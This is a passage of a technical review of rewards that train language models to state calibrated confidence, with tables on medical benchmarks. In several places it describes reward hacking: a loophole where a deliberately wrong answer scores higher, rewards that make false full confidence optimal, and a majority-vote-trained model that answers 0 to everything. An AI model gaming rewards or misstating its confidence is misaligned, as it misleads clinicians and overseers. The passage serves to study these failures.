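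A developer who wants to keep the log score can limit how extreme the stated confidence may be and give the score less weight. Tan and colleagues' scaled-down version showed no sign of the problem. The developer can also let the calibration reward change only the words that state the confidence, so that training cannot make the answers worse.

### What RLCR achieved on general questions

The main experiments on RLCR used no medical training data. Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO with 32 responses per question. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each missing none, one or both of the necessary passages, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems.

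They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
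| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The correctness-only model answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had stated full confidence every time. Almost all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1. The RLCR model used the whole range, with many values between 0.4 and 0.8. These less extreme values were justified, since the share of correct answers at each confidence level was close to the level stated.

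Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to do the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model achieved 0.09 even without the analysis. On unfamiliar questions, however, RLCR models remained overconfident and sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The gain was also smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

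Training for calibration may reduce accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues found that RLCR did so on hard mathematics. They suggest that when an overconfident model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, a training step that improves accuracy also tends to raise confidence, while a step that improves calibration lowers it, so the two push the same weights in opposite directions. This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible model, not the process of training towards it.

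To fix this, they reward the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. They compare the stated confidence with both the correctness of the single answer and the share of correct answers in the group. In the earlier example of aortic dissection, where three of eight answers were correct, that share would be 0.375. With this method, Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and beat RLCR by 4.3% on average over five mathematics benchmarks. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after.

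A reward can penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence and still favour honest probabilities. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives $q$, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A model that is 60% sure earns the most on average by stating 0.6. Stating 0.8 lowers its average reward by 0.077 and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038, whereas under RLCR both mistakes lower it by 0.04. Rewards of this kind generally produced less overconfident models. But on one mathematics set, accuracy on easy questions fell to 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with a correctness-only reward, even though in theory it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

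Researchers are still changing the reward design. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR reward and adds confidence stated during the reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards based on how a model's confidences compare across questions, and reports that removing the Brier term once these are added makes little difference or helps.

### Amazon's comparison with supervised fine-tuning

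Confidence can also be measured without the model stating it. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability it assigned to the token "B" can serve as its confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied this measure at Amazon in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, then tested them on those tasks and on similar datasets not used in training. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions are typical, except that GRPO's calibration disadvantage was usually larger on the unfamiliar datasets than in these results.

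| Method | Accuracy, familiar dataset | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar dataset | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| Calibration-aware method | 82.4% | 0.106 | 95.6% | 0.018 |

Across all the tests, reinforcement learning was about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but worse calibrated. SFT was better calibrated partly because, in this experiment, it trained the model to maximise the log of the probability of the correct option, which is a proper scoring rule called the log score. The GRPO models also reasoned before answering, while the SFT models did not, so the training method was not the only difference between them.

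Before training, more than 94% of sampled answers had a final token with a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no answers with lower probabilities to favour. Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer, taken from another question. The model switched its answer at least 92% of the time, and still gave the new answer a probability close to 1. The final token therefore matches the conclusion of the reasoning, and its probability carries little information about whether that conclusion is true.

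The calibration-aware method applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate training target to the final token. When the answer is right, the target is full probability on that answer. When it is wrong, the target is equal probability for every option. This reduced overconfidence while keeping most of the accuracy, but the target still encourages some overconfidence because its average is higher than the chance that the answer is right. With two options, an answer that is right 60% of the time has an average target of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

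### Patients whose outcome is partly chance

Training a model to give prognoses is harder than training it to answer exam questions, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance outcomes even with a log-score reward, while two other reinforcement learning methods left them well calibrated. The overconfidence arose because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

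Suppose 100 patients each have an 80% risk of dying, and a model's sampled predictions all lie close to 80%. For the 80 who die, the higher predictions score better, so the update pushes the risk estimate up. For the 20 who survive, it pushes the estimate down. A proper scoring rule makes each downward push four times as strong, so the pushes balance at 80%. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes every push equally strong, so the 80 upward pushes outweigh the 20 downward ones and the estimate drifts toward 100%. A risk of 20% would drift toward zero in the same way.

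The training algorithm can therefore produce unjustifiably extreme predictions even when the reward favours honest probabilities. Damani and colleagues left out the division when they trained models with RLCR, and leaving it out is also advisable when training a model on patient outcomes.

### Medical results

The medical evidence is more limited. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the log score to train Llama-3-8B on general trivia, then tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model gave an answer followed by its confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, and training changed only the confidence. This kept accuracy stable and removed the incentive to answer wrongly.

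On trivia, the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023. On MedQA it fell from 0.448 to 0.115, although the model had not been trained this way on medical questions, and accuracy stayed at about 51%. A constant confidence of 51% would have given an even lower ECE, but the model also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 51%, which is about chance, to 66%. This is useful, but the model still makes many confident errors.

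*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) applied the log score to reports on chest X-rays. Its method, ConRad, trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model MedGemma with GRPO, again changing only the confidence. One version, trained on 3,000 examples, gave a single confidence for the whole report, and the other, trained on 1,500, gave one for each sentence.

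| Test | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Each sentence | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Whole report, X-rays from a different collection | 0.310 | 0.034 |

ConRad trained the confidence for a whole report to predict a quality score between 0 and 1, so a confidence of 0.3 means an expected score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is correct. The average score was about 0.25, so a model could have achieved a low ECE by always stating 0.25. ConRad did better than a constant prediction, since its confidence had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual score, up from 0.14.

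The sentence version might help radiologists identify which sentences are more reliable. The reference report supported 42% of all sentences, but 56% of those with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. ConRad gave full confidence to only 53 sentences, compared with 1,379 for the untrained model. Just 64% of those 53 had support, so ConRad was still too confident when it gave its highest rating. Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review rather than deleting them, because many contain correct findings.

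A reward can be called a calibration reward without being a proper scoring rule. *CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about medical images. Its reward adds the model's confidence if the answer is right and subtracts half of it if the answer is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, a confidence of *q* earns $q(1.5p - 0.5)$ on average. Full confidence maximises this whenever *p* is above one third, so the model earns the most by reporting certainty even when its answer has a 40% chance of being right.

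CARE nevertheless had the lowest calibration error among the models tested. Du and colleagues conclude that the reward aligned confidence with correctness, but the error probably fell mainly because the model was right more often. Its confidence rose during training and seems to have stayed close to the maximum. On the three benchmarks, accuracy was 0.767, 0.873 and 0.689, and ECE was 0.202, 0.115 and 0.290. Each pair adds up to almost 1, as it would if the model were nearly certain of every answer.

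### Confidence in what the label will be

In the proof that reporting honest probabilities maximises expected reward, *p* is the probability that the answer will be labelled correct. This is close to the probability that the answer is true when the label is based on the outcome, but when an expert provides the label, it is the probability that the expert will agree with the answer.

Suppose a model suggests an unusual diagnosis that a definitive test would confirm in seven out of ten such patients, but that clinicians reading the same notes would accept in only one out of ten. The best confidence to state is 70% if the labels are outcomes and 10% if they are expert judgments. A doctor who saw "10%" would naturally take it as the chance that the patient has the disease, although it would be a perfectly calibrated forecast only of whether other doctors would accept the diagnosis.

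All the medical studies above have this limitation to some degree. MedQA compares answers with an exam key. ConRad's quality score comes from a language model that compares the report with one a radiologist wrote. If ConRad reports a small nodule that the radiologist overlooked, the sentence counts as unsupported, and training lowers the model's confidence in such findings. Three clinical raters also judged 50 of ConRad's reports, and its confidence matched their average ratings better than the untrained model's did (an ECE of 0.099 against 0.537). That is reassuring about the language-model judge, but it is still a comparison with expert opinion. Testing whether the confidence tracks disease would require comparing it with CT scans or with what later happened to the patients.

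## Penalising extreme predictions as such

An extremity penalty grows as a prediction moves away from the middle of the scale, regardless of what happened to the patient. Even a model with perfect estimates therefore gets a higher reward for shifting them toward the middle.

### How far the penalty moves a prediction

Let *p* be a patient's true risk and *q* the risk the model states. Take the Brier score and add a penalty of weight *w* for distance from 0.5. The expected total penalty is

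$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p) + w(q-0.5)^2$$

Its slope, $2(q-p) + 2w(q-0.5)$, is zero at

$$q = \frac{p + w/2}{1+w}$$

The best report is therefore a weighted average of the true risk and 0.5. With $w = 0.25$, a true risk of 2% becomes 11.6% and one of 95% becomes 86%. A patient with no risk gets 10%, and one who is certain to die gets 90%. With $w = 1$, the best report always lies between 25% and 75%.

With the Brier score in the reward, the best stated confidence still depends on how likely the answer is to be correct. If the reward is only a point for a correct answer minus an extremity penalty on the stated confidence, nothing offsets the penalty, and the best confidence is 50% for every question, however small *w* is. Stating 50% every time is like answering 0 to every item on a script concordance test.

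Developers already use a similar pull in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), called label smoothing. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives a formula that replaces the usual target of 1 for the right option and 0 for the others with one that mixes in a small equal share for every option. With two options, the log score and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the best report is $0.8p + 0.1$, exactly what the extremity penalty gives with $w = 0.25$. With ten candidate diagnoses, the pull is toward 10% each. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) recommends label smoothing against the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes. It can help a model that is too confident, but the developer's setting determines the size of the pull, not a measurement of how overconfident the model is.

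### What happens at a treatment threshold

Doctors often act on a risk estimate when it passes a threshold. A common recommendation for women with an ovarian tumour is advanced cancer surgery if the risk of malignancy is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues tested a prediction model called ADNEX at this threshold on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. It estimated a risk of at least 10% for 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Of the 316 women below the threshold, 20 had cancer.

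Applying the pull with $w = 0.25$ to ADNEX's estimates leaves none below 10%, so all 894 women qualify for advanced surgery and the model becomes useless for this decision. The 20 women whose cancers were missed now get the right operation, but 296 more women have major surgery for a benign tumour. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, so treating 20 more cancers would justify at most 180 unnecessary operations.

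The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the usual measure of discrimination, would not change. Because *q* always increases with *p*, every pair of patients stays in the same order, and ADNEX would keep its AUROC of 0.91. The Brier score would change only slightly. For a patient with a 2% risk, the expected penalty would rise from 0.020 to 0.029. The calibration slope is much more sensitive. In a population of patients at 2% risk and patients at 95% risk, the pull would raise the slope from 1 to 1.78, which clearly shows that the predictions are too moderate.

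A hospital that knew *w* could correct for this by moving its threshold from 10% to 18%. More realistically, it would recalibrate the model on its own patients' outcomes. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) did this for a system that estimates the risk of appendicitis in children. Recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.046 on the internal patients and from 0.150 to 0.140 on patients in Düsseldorf, without changing the ranking. The original calibration slopes were 1.11 and 0.51, so the predictions were slightly too moderate for the internal patients and far too extreme for those in Düsseldorf, and no fixed extremity penalty could have suited both groups.

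### Pulling toward the base rate

The middle of the scale is an odd target for most medical risks. Suppose 3% of the patients in an emergency department are having a heart attack. With $w = 0.25$, the pull toward 0.5 raises the average stated risk to 12.4%, four times the truth. A penalty of $w(q-b)^2$, where *b* is the base rate (the share of patients who have the disease), gives instead

$$q = \frac{p + wb}{1+w}$$

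The average then stays at 3%, but predictions for high-risk patients are too low, with a true 95% becoming 77%. At a 10% treatment threshold, patients with a true risk between 10% and about 11.8% would have predictions below the threshold and go untreated, whereas the pull toward 0.5 leads to overtreatment.

Statisticians have a good reason to shrink predictions toward the average. A model fitted to too few patients fits noise as well as signal, and its predictions for new patients come out too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues suggest penalised regression, which limits how much each predictor can change the estimate, but warn that it is no "miracle solution" in small datasets. The base rate also varies from place to place. Of the patients used to develop the coronary artery disease model mentioned earlier, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% of those in Innsbruck. A reward that pulled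 predictions toward 31% would have used the wrong base rate for the Innsbruck patients.

### The opposite error: a bonus for exaggeration

Some reward designs push predictions towards 0 or 1. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, trained language models to predict death in hospital and readmission from electronic health records. Their method, EAG-RL, scores each prediction with the log score plus a bonus that grows as the prediction moves from 0.5 towards the correct outcome. If the patient dies and the predicted probability of death, *q*, is above 0.5, the bonus is $\beta(q-0.5)$. If the patient survives and *q* is below 0.5, the bonus is $\beta(0.5-q)$. A prediction on the wrong side of 0.5 gets no bonus.

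For a patient whose risk *p* is above one half, a report on that side earns on average

$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q) + \beta p(q-0.5)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$q - p = \beta p\,q(1-q)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever *q* is between 0 and 1, so the best report is always more extreme than the truth. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, the equation becomes $0.7q^2 + 0.3q - 0.7 = 0$, which gives a best report of 0.81. The other term in EAG-RL's reward, for attending to the same features as a specialised model, does not contain *q*, so it does not change the best report.

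The table compares the best reports under the two penalties and the bonus, with $w = 0.25$, a base rate of 3% and $\beta = 1$.

| True risk | Pull toward 50% | Pull toward base rate | Bonus for the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 15% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 70% | 66.0% | 56.6% | 80.8% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 97.4% |

At a 10% treatment threshold, the bonus would leave patients with a risk between 10% and about 17% untreated, including a patient at 15%. For a patient with a 50% risk, the best report is either 38% or 62%, which earn the same reward on average. A report between 38% and 62% is never the best one, whatever the patient's risk.

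Fang and colleagues evaluated their models by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both depend only on the order of the patients. The bonus preserves that order, so neither measure could reveal exaggeration. It is unknown whether the trained models exaggerated. EAG-RL also normalises its rewards within each group, and dividing by the standard deviation can by itself drive predictions of chance outcomes toward the extremes. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a diagnostic agent's confidence with the log score and no bonus, so the agent maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

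*SEVA* (2026), a system for checking whether sources support a claim, has the same fault as CARE's confidence reward. Its calibration term adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating full confidence whenever its chance of being right is above 40%. The stated reason for the unequal weights is that the harm from an overconfident error outweighs the benefit of a confident success, but that would call for the larger weight on errors.

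### Penalising errors without penalising extremity

A penalty for being wrong can leave honest probabilities as the best report, as long as its size does not depend on the stated probability. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) starts from the fact that, with three or more options, the Brier score can penalise a forecast whose top choice is right more than one whose top choice is wrong. A forecast that gives 51% to a wrong diagnosis and 49% to the right one gets a penalty of 0.520, while a forecast whose top choice is right can get 0.653. Adding a fixed penalty for every wrong top choice can restore the order. Honest probabilities remain the best report because the expected fixed penalty is lowest when the forecast ranks the most probable diagnosis first, as an honest forecast does.

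The penalty need not be large. With three options, the smallest sufficient penalty is a quarter of the one earlier work proposed, and Ahmadian points out that a larger one moves the score away from measuring calibration and closer to counting errors. Ahmadian studied the score as a way of choosing between versions of a classifier, not as a reward for a language model, but the argument about honesty applies to both.

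*CURA* (2026) also targets errors, training a clinical risk model with a loss that is small for confident, correct predictions and large for confident mistakes. The model can then predict a very low risk for a patient who is clearly well and incur only a small loss, whereas an extremity penalty would penalise that prediction.

### Prompt4Trust: punishing confident errors more

Developers of medical models often want confident errors to cost more than needless doubt. Kriz, Janes and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt4Trust*, built a reward for this purpose. If *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

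$$r = \begin{cases} \ln q & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \ln(1-q) - 1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer with 10% confidence receives a reward of −2.30, and a wrong one with 90% confidence receives −3.30. A response that the program cannot parse receives −27.6.

Kriz and colleagues describe the extra −1 as discouraging overconfidence, but it is the same at every level of confidence. An answer with a chance *p* of being right earns on average

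$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q) - (1-p)$$

The last term does not contain *q*, so the best report is still $q = p$. The −1 adds an incentive to answer correctly. Adding 1 to every reward turns the formula into the log score plus a point for correctness, which has the loophole that Tan and colleagues demonstrated, where a deliberately wrong answer to a hard question can earn more than an honest attempt.

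In the experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters read a multiple-choice question about a medical image, without seeing the image, and wrote short guidance. A second model, with 2 billion parameters, received the image, the question and the guidance, and gave an answer with a confidence out of 100. The experiment trained only the first model, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on 5,000 questions, with eight samples per question and without normalising the rewards. The test had 2,000 four-option questions, mostly about radiology.

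| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence when wrong | Accuracy at 85% confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a confidence | 40.4% | 0.517 | 0.523 | 96% | 44.7% |
| Adding "do not be over-confident" | 44.3% | 0.493 | 0.496 | 94% | 47.0% |
| Agreement among 21 samples | 36.6% | 0.265 | 0.323 | 56% | 50.7% |
| Prompt4Trust | 46.0% | 0.163 | 0.264 | 57% | 76.9% |

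Prompt4Trust is a large improvement over simply asking the model for its confidence, but its Brier score of 0.264 is still slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% for every answer. Unlike such a model, Prompt4Trust can pick out its more reliable answers. When it stated at least 85% confidence, it was right 77% of the time, which is overconfident but useful for sorting answers. When it stated 40% or less, it was underconfident. Kriz and colleagues welcome this underconfidence as a safety margin, but the reward does not encourage it, so it is more likely a by-product of imperfect training.

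Accuracy rose, so the trained model does not seem to have exploited the loophole, possibly because it only wrote guidance and could not choose the answer. When two larger models received the same guidance, their calibration improved, but accuracy fell from 52.2% to 48.7% for one and from 54.4% to 51.2% for the other. This drop could be an early form of the problem, or it could have happened because the guidance was tuned to a different model.

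Doubling the Brier penalty for wrong answers is enough to make a reward favour understatement. A model that thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being right then scores best on average by reporting $p/(2-p)$, so a model that is 70% sure does best by stating 54%. A developer can also encourage caution without rewarding false reports. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, none of which gives a model a reason to misstate its confidence, and ranked them by how lightly they punish overconfidence relative to underconfidence. The trained models' overconfidence mostly followed that ranking.

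The choice of proper score also affects the results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model with each of five proper scores. Training with the log score gave the lowest calibration error, while the Brier score gave the best ranking of events.

### Should a medical probability be cautious?

The case for deliberate caution is strongest when a confident error can kill. A doctor who reads "2% risk of heart attack" may send the patient home, whereas one who reads "12%" orders a blood test. Wrongly sending the patient home can be fatal, while an unnecessary test takes a few hours and costs some money. Doctors also cannot check where a model's confidence comes from, so a margin for error seems prudent.

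Environmental regulators had this argument decades ago. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated a chemical's cancer risk at its "plausible upper bound" rather than its most likely value. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, objected that small safety margins multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one for safety, the estimate is 32 times too high. The margins also differ between chemicals, so regulators may spend their effort on an exaggerated risk and neglect a larger one, which could leave the public less safe.

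A hospital faces the same problem when it has too few scanners and beds for its patients. With the pull toward 50%, patients with true risks of 1% and 10% have reported risks of 10.8% and 18%. The tenfold difference in risk looks less than twofold, which makes it harder to see who should go first.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to keep measuring a risk separate from deciding what to do about it. In medicine the decision threshold already does the second job. If missing a disease is *k* times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, treatment is worthwhile when

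$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With $k = 9$ the threshold is 10%, and with $k = 19$ it is 5%. Van Calster and colleagues mention clinicians from different countries who proposed thresholds for ovarian surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. These clinicians can all use the same honest probability, but an estimate that already includes someone's safety margin suits at most one of them. Anyone who uses that estimate and also lowers the threshold counts the danger twice.

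Not everyone agreed with the EPA's critics. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, warned against hasty changes to the agency's methods and wanted to preserve both good science and prudence. In 1978, Talbot Page made an analytical case for conservatism, which the National Academies summarise. Page proposed weighing the harm from wrongly declaring a substance safe against the harm from wrongly declaring it dangerous, taking into account the probability of each. This argument supports cautious decisions, but it requires undistorted probabilities, and the difficulty for Page was that these are hard to obtain. They are also hard to obtain when a language model assesses a kind of patient it has rarely encountered. Its estimates for such patients should be less extreme because it has less information, and a proper score tested on them would reward that moderation without a separate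 penalty.

The reply holds only if somebody applies a threshold, and a patient who reads "2%" from a chatbot at home may not have one. For such uses, a developer can add a reward for the advice, penalising the model far more for telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home than for sending a healthy one for a test. If these penalties are fixed in advance and the reward is added to a proper score for the probability, the model does best by reporting the probability it actually estimates. It can then state a 2% risk and still recommend the test.

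## Rewarding consistency

A consistency reward compares a model's outputs with one another, whereas a calibration reward compares a prediction with what happened to the patient. Developers can therefore often calculate a consistency reward without knowing the right answer, but a model can also earn it while being wrong. For example, a model that answers "heart attack" for every patient is perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore worth rewarding only alongside a test of whether the answers are correct.

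Developers use "consistency" to mean at least four kinds of agreement: between a model's reasoning and its answer, between repeated answers to the same question, between predictions for similar patients, and between successive diagnoses as test results arrive. Each kind needs a different reward formula and has different failure modes.

### Between reasoning and answer

*Clinical-R1* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model that contradicts itself on an exam question about which risk factor is responsible for a 77-year-old woman's lymphoma. The model reasons that her earlier radiation therapy is "a big risk factor", then answers "previous breast cancer". A reward for correctness alone gives this answer 0 because it is wrong, but it would give full marks to a right answer that contradicted the model's reasoning.

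Their reward for a response is

$$R = 10\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

The last term is the share of "effective" tokens in the response. It discourages irrelevant text, such as a sudden switch into another language, but despite its name it does not compare the reasoning with the answer. The middle term rewards connecting the two. It gives 1 point for putting the reasoning and the conclusion in separate marked sections, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning.

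Gu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested it on MedQA and two other sets. Some versions first learned from example answers by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| Reward for correctness and format | 50.4% | 49.9% | 12.6% |
| Full reward | 52.4% | 55.1% | 14.9% |
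| Examples, then correctness and format | 51.1% | 48.9% | 12.6% |
| Examples, then full reward | 53.1% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

The full reward also made the model cite the patient's own findings more often. On MedMCQA, language-model judges counted 5.4 such citations per answer, compared with 1.5 under the simpler reward. They counted 0.64 unsupported claims per answer, fewer than the 0.85 under the simpler reward but more than the 0.40 before training. The comparison is between whole rewards, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the reference to the reasoning, the required layout or the token term. A rule can detect that a conclusion refers to an earlier finding more easily than it can check that the finding supports the conclusion.

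Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about medical images, with a reward of 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.1 if GPT-4o judged that the reasoning supported the answer. Adding this consistency reward to the correctness reward raised accuracy from 74.1% to 76.9% on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points on four other benchmarks. Rewarding consistency can therefore improve correctness as well as presentation, perhaps because it trains the model to base its answers on its reasoning.

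Wrong answers can also earn the 0.1 reward for consistency. Suppose all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong, but the reasoning supports the answer in six of them. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. The update therefore teaches the model to argue coherently for a wrong diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out questions that the untrained model got wrong in all ten trial attempts.

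Another solution is to multiply instead of add. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAD-R1*, multiply the consistency score by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so eight wrong answers all get a consistency reward of zero. They also noticed that reasoning and answer can agree perfectly about an abnormality that is not in the image. Their judge, a medical model that sees the image, therefore checks five things, including whether the image supports the reasoning and whether the reasoning invents any findings. *MOCC-R1* (2026), on replies from a simulated counsellor, uses a softer version:

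$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times [\alpha + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{consistency}}]$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, an entirely inconsistent reply keeps half its reward, and a worthless reply gets nothing however consistent it is. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) includes correctness in its consistency measure by basing the bonus on how likely the reasoning makes the *correct* answer, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the model.

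None of these formulas shows that the reasoning produced the answer, because a model can produce an answer first and then write reasoning to match. *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026) trains a pathology model to report cell counts and then answer a question that depends on them, and uses fixed rules to check that the answer follows from the counts. This catches a right answer that contradicts the reported counts, but a model could still pass by guessing the answer and reporting counts that fit, which would be detected only by comparing the reported counts with the true ones.

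### Between repeated answers

An answer that a model gives nearly every time is more likely to be right than one it gives occasionally. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses this to compute rewards without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1.

Rewarding the most common answer fails when that answer is wrong. If five of eight samples for the earlier patient with a torn aorta are now "heart attack" and three are "aortic dissection", the mean reward under the majority vote is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

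| Diagnosis | Answers | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Advantage with a correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Aortic dissection (right) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

The majority vote produces the exact opposite of the correct update. After a few such steps, the model may no longer sample "aortic dissection", and then no reward can restore that answer.

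Taking more samples does not help if the model favours the wrong answer. If the correct diagnosis is aortic dissection, but the model outputs "heart attack" 60% of the time and "aortic dissection" 40% of the time, the correct diagnosis wins an eight-sample majority vote about 17% of the time and a 64-sample vote about 4% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

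Majority-vote training nevertheless often works. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, explain that a model's errors are often scattered over many answers. If the most common answer is wrong but accounts for only a few samples, most of the other wrong answers still lose reward, which is partly useful. The training does harm when a systematic mistake attracts most of the samples. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the vote share a component across whole batches of questions. A habit of choosing the more common disease would be such an error, and it would push the weights in the same direction on many questions.

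A model can also learn to agree with itself without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated problems. On a problem about a sugar solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but then answered 0. All its samples did the same, so each earned the full reward. Rewarding agreement between answers had made the model's answers inconsistent with its reasoning.

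Less extreme versions are harder to notice. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on competition mathematics with majority votes learned to give consistent answers much faster than one trained on true answers, but its accuracy did not rise to match. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse. Newer methods discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers start to disappear, but their reward still depends on the model's own answers.

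*MedZERO* (2026) trains a medical model using a reward based on majority vote and a second reward for reasoning supported by retrieved medical evidence. The second reward makes it harder to earn the full reward with an arbitrary answer such as 0. It offers less protection against a mistaken diagnosis of heart attack, because a model can retrieve accurate evidence about heart attacks and apply it to the wrong patient.

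A developer could also take the vote across several wordings of the same case, since a diagnosis shouldn't depend on whether the note says "pain spreading to the back" or "chest pain radiating posteriorly". But a model could get this reward by ignoring where the pain spreads. Jiang and colleagues address the equivalent problem in images by rewarding a change of answer. Their model is given each image both intact and corrupted, and receives an extra 0.1 if it is right on the intact image and wrong on the corrupted one. A model that is right on both may have relied on the text of the question. Adding this reward to the correctness reward raised accuracy on VQA-RAD from 74.1% to 76.5%, and adding both consistency rewards raised it to 78.5%. A developer could adapt this to written cases by removing the decisive finding and checking that the diagnosis changes.

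### Rescuing a correct minority

CoRE (Consensus Rewards via Equilibrium) is meant to find the right answer when it is not the most common one among the model's samples. It uses the same samples as a majority vote, but also uses the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence while generating them.

One method links every pair of responses that give the same answer. The link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. A repeated calculation then shifts weight toward the responses with the strongest links until it settles on one group, whose answer becomes the label. Responses in that group receive a higher reward the more strongly they are linked to it, and responses with any other answer receive none. Questions with weak agreement also have less influence on training.

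Mehrish and Vascon work out when a correct minority can win. If *n* right answers compete with a larger group of *m* wrong ones, and the model is equally confident in both, the right answers win only if

$$\frac{\text{link strength among right answers}}{\text{link strength among wrong answers}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

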